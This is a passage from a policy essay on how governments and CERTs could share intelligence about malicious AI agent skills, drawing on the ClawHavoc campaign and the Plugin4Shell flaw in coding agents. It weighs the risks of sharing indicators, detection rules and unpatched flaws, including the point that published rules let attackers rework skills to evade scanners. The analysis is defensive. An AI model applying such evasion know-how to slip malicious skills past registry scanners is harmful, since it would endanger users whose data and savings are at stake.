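This objection shows that governments shouldn't build another database of malware samples, but it is less convincing when applied to information about victims. The companies that investigated ClawHavoc never published a count of infected computers. The police are more likely than those companies to hear from someone whose savings were stolen, and a CERT may hear from the hospital or ministry where an employee installed the skill. If twenty people in five countries report emptied cryptocurrency wallets, five separate police forces probably wouldn't notice that all the victims used the same skill, but an investigator who can see all the reports might.

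In its contribution to the white paper, INTERPOL asks for common terms, structured reports and trusted channels so that police can share what they see. It also wants to protect personal data and ongoing investigations. A police force could meet both aims by sharing a malicious skill's name and hash but withholding the victims' names.

Governments can also reach organisations that the private networks leave out. A school or small charity probably can't pay for a threat-intelligence service as a large bank can, and it may depend entirely on its national CERT. ThaiCERT's February notice about ClawHavoc was little use to such organisations because it had no hashes or addresses.

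### Warnings can still help months later

Government warnings will come too late to save the first victims. In the fastest intrusions, the median time from break-in to theft is 72 minutes, according to incident-response data cited in the white paper, and AMOS could steal all the data it targeted in a single run.

Sharing intelligence is more likely to protect later victims, because campaigns last much longer than individual thefts. People could still download OmniCog, which used ClawHavoc's server, about 14 weeks after Antiy CERT published the server's address. If a diplomatic channel had taken a month to pass on the address, there would still have been about ten weeks to use it to protect people.

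The address in this example was public the whole time, so a lack of sharing can't have been the main problem. Nobody had the job of acting on it.

I think this is the most serious objection to the third premise, but it can be partly met.

Sending a record directly to the registry, in a format its software can check against every skill, at least makes it clear who should act, which publishing a blog post does not. Governments could pay for staff to handle these records, or require large registries to employ such staff.

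Official channels also have a poor record. In 1999, American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question is whether the two countries will use the new mechanism effectively. Economic officials lead the current talks, so a file hash would have to go from the US Treasury through a Chinese vice-premier to CNCERT. The two countries' response teams would do better to write to each other directly.

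### Indicators and unpatched flaws

Whether the benefit exceeds the risk depends on what governments share.

| Information | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker or rival | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill name, hash, malicious domain, publisher's account | Can search for it and block it at once | Shows that defenders have noticed the campaign | Everyone |
| Description of the trick | Helps people recognise reworded copies | May inspire imitators | Everyone, without the working details |
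| Detection rule | Finds new versions | Lets an attacker rewrite a skill until it passes | Defenders who agree to keep it private |
| Names of victims | Lets someone warn them | Gives a list of easy targets | The victims' own CERT |
| Unpatched flaw in an agent | Little, unless there is a workaround | May give access to every affected machine | The agent's maker, until there is a fix |

Sharing the indicators in the first row carries little risk. It alerts the attackers, who may move to a new server. But moving takes them time, and security companies already accept this risk whenever they publish a report.

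Detection rules need more care, because if defenders publish the exact pattern that a scanner looks for, an attacker can change the skill to avoid it. A government can instead say which skill is malicious and what it does. The recipient can then run the skill to confirm this without learning how the sender found it.

Sharing intelligence is most dangerous when it covers unpatched flaws. AIR reported Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how coding agents installed pinned plugins, in June but didn't verify OpenAI's fix until August. If the US and Chinese governments had also received the details in June, each would have had weeks to use the flaw against programmers in the other country. Even a well-meaning official who received the report might have had to pass it to an agency that breaks into foreign computers.

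Once a fix is out, users need to know about the flaw quickly, and governments should help inform them. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell without announcing it, which kept the flaw secret for longer than necessary.

### False reports

A wrong accusation can do more damage when several countries act on it. Suppose five governments each scan the registry from the earlier example, where one scanner raised 598 false alarms among 29,900 harmless skills. If the scanners made unrelated mistakes and the governments pooled every alert, about 2,900 harmless skills would be on the shared list. Governments should therefore share only skills that a person has confirmed as malicious.

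A government could also make a false report on purpose, to get rid of a skill that helps people avoid censorship or one that competes with a local company's product. Registries can protect honest publishers by asking for reproducible evidence, telling publishers why their skill was removed, and allowing appeals. If a report looks urgent, the registry can hide the skill for a few days while someone checks.

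These safeguards slow removals, and some people will install a malicious skill in the meantime. The delay is probably still justified when a report comes from a government, since the registry may find it hard to tell a mistake from a political request.

### Sharing between rivals

The United States and China distrust each other over much more than skills. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers are using them. Chinese officials see America's wish to widen its lead as the main problem, according to George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group. Each government may suspect that a warning about its country's agents is meant to damage a competitor.

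Supporters of the talks reply that cooperation doesn't depend on trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, describes a dialogue based on "mutual interest" between governments that don't trust each other. Xiao (2026) similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition.

This reply works well for indicators, because the recipient can check them. If China's CERT reports that a skill steals passwords, an American analyst can run the skill in a sandbox to check. Antiy CERT built on the findings of Koi, a foreign company, in this way. The reply works badly for claims about who was behind an attack, because they often rest on secret evidence. Warnings between rivals should therefore name the skill and describe its behaviour without accusing anyone.

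Neither government is likely to report a malicious skill that its own spies made, so the intelligence they share would mostly concern ordinary criminals. That would still cover most of the problem, because the largest known campaigns have looked like the work of thieves.

### Four possible arrangements

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they would exchange | Main weakness for malicious skills |
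|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Two governments | Alerts about serious AI incidents | Most skills are too minor for it |
| Network of middle powers | CERTs in countries without the leading AI companies | Indicators and tested warnings | Much of the evidence is with American companies |
| OECD | Member governments | Shared definitions and a public record of incidents | Its record of ClawHavoc had no indicators, and China isn't a member |
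| INTAiC | AI and security companies, researchers, public agencies and civil society | A yearly analysis of how attackers misuse AI | Too slow to stop a campaign |

The US–China channel is worth having for the rare case in which a hijacked swarm of agents looks like an act of war. But it depends heavily on relations between the two countries' leaders, and its predecessor ended after one election.

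A network of middle powers, countries such as Canada or Singapore that have capable cybersecurity agencies but don't lead AI development, would be less exposed to that rivalry. They could agree on a common record for malicious skills and test each other's reports. But they would still depend on GitHub, Vercel and other American companies for much of the evidence, and US law gives a company less protection when it shares information with a foreign government than with a private business abroad.

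The OECD could make records of AI incidents comparable across countries. The Paris Peace Forum notes that there is no agreed standard for marking a cyber incident as AI-related. In ClawHavoc, attackers used an agent's registry to spread ordinary malware, so without a standard, one country might count it as an AI incident and another as theft. The OECD already separates incidents from hazards, and it could add a label for attacks aimed at agents, which would distinguish malicious skills from attacks carried out with AI.

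INTAiC, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace, is a Paris Peace Forum project. Its founders describe it as a periodic synthesis rather than a real-time exchange. Members choose what to contribute and keep control of their data. The first AI-Cyber Threat Index was due at the forum's meeting in November 2026, with a new edition each year.

The index is meant to measure how much AI helps attackers and what harm results, so malicious skills are outside its main purpose. But its planned sources include trends in prompt injection and anonymous incident records from ISACs. INTAiC could use these to try to estimate how many people malicious skills have harmed, which no one has done for ClawHavoc. It could also train officials in middle powers, which is another part of its plan.

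None of these arrangements would get a new hash to a registry within hours. The public list of malicious npm and PyPI packages already does something close to this, and security companies and registries could extend it to skills without waiting for an agreement between governments. National CERTs could then translate its entries, add reports from victims and send them to organisations that don't follow security blogs. Washington's opposition to global AI rules needn't prevent this, since nobody would have to join an agreement.
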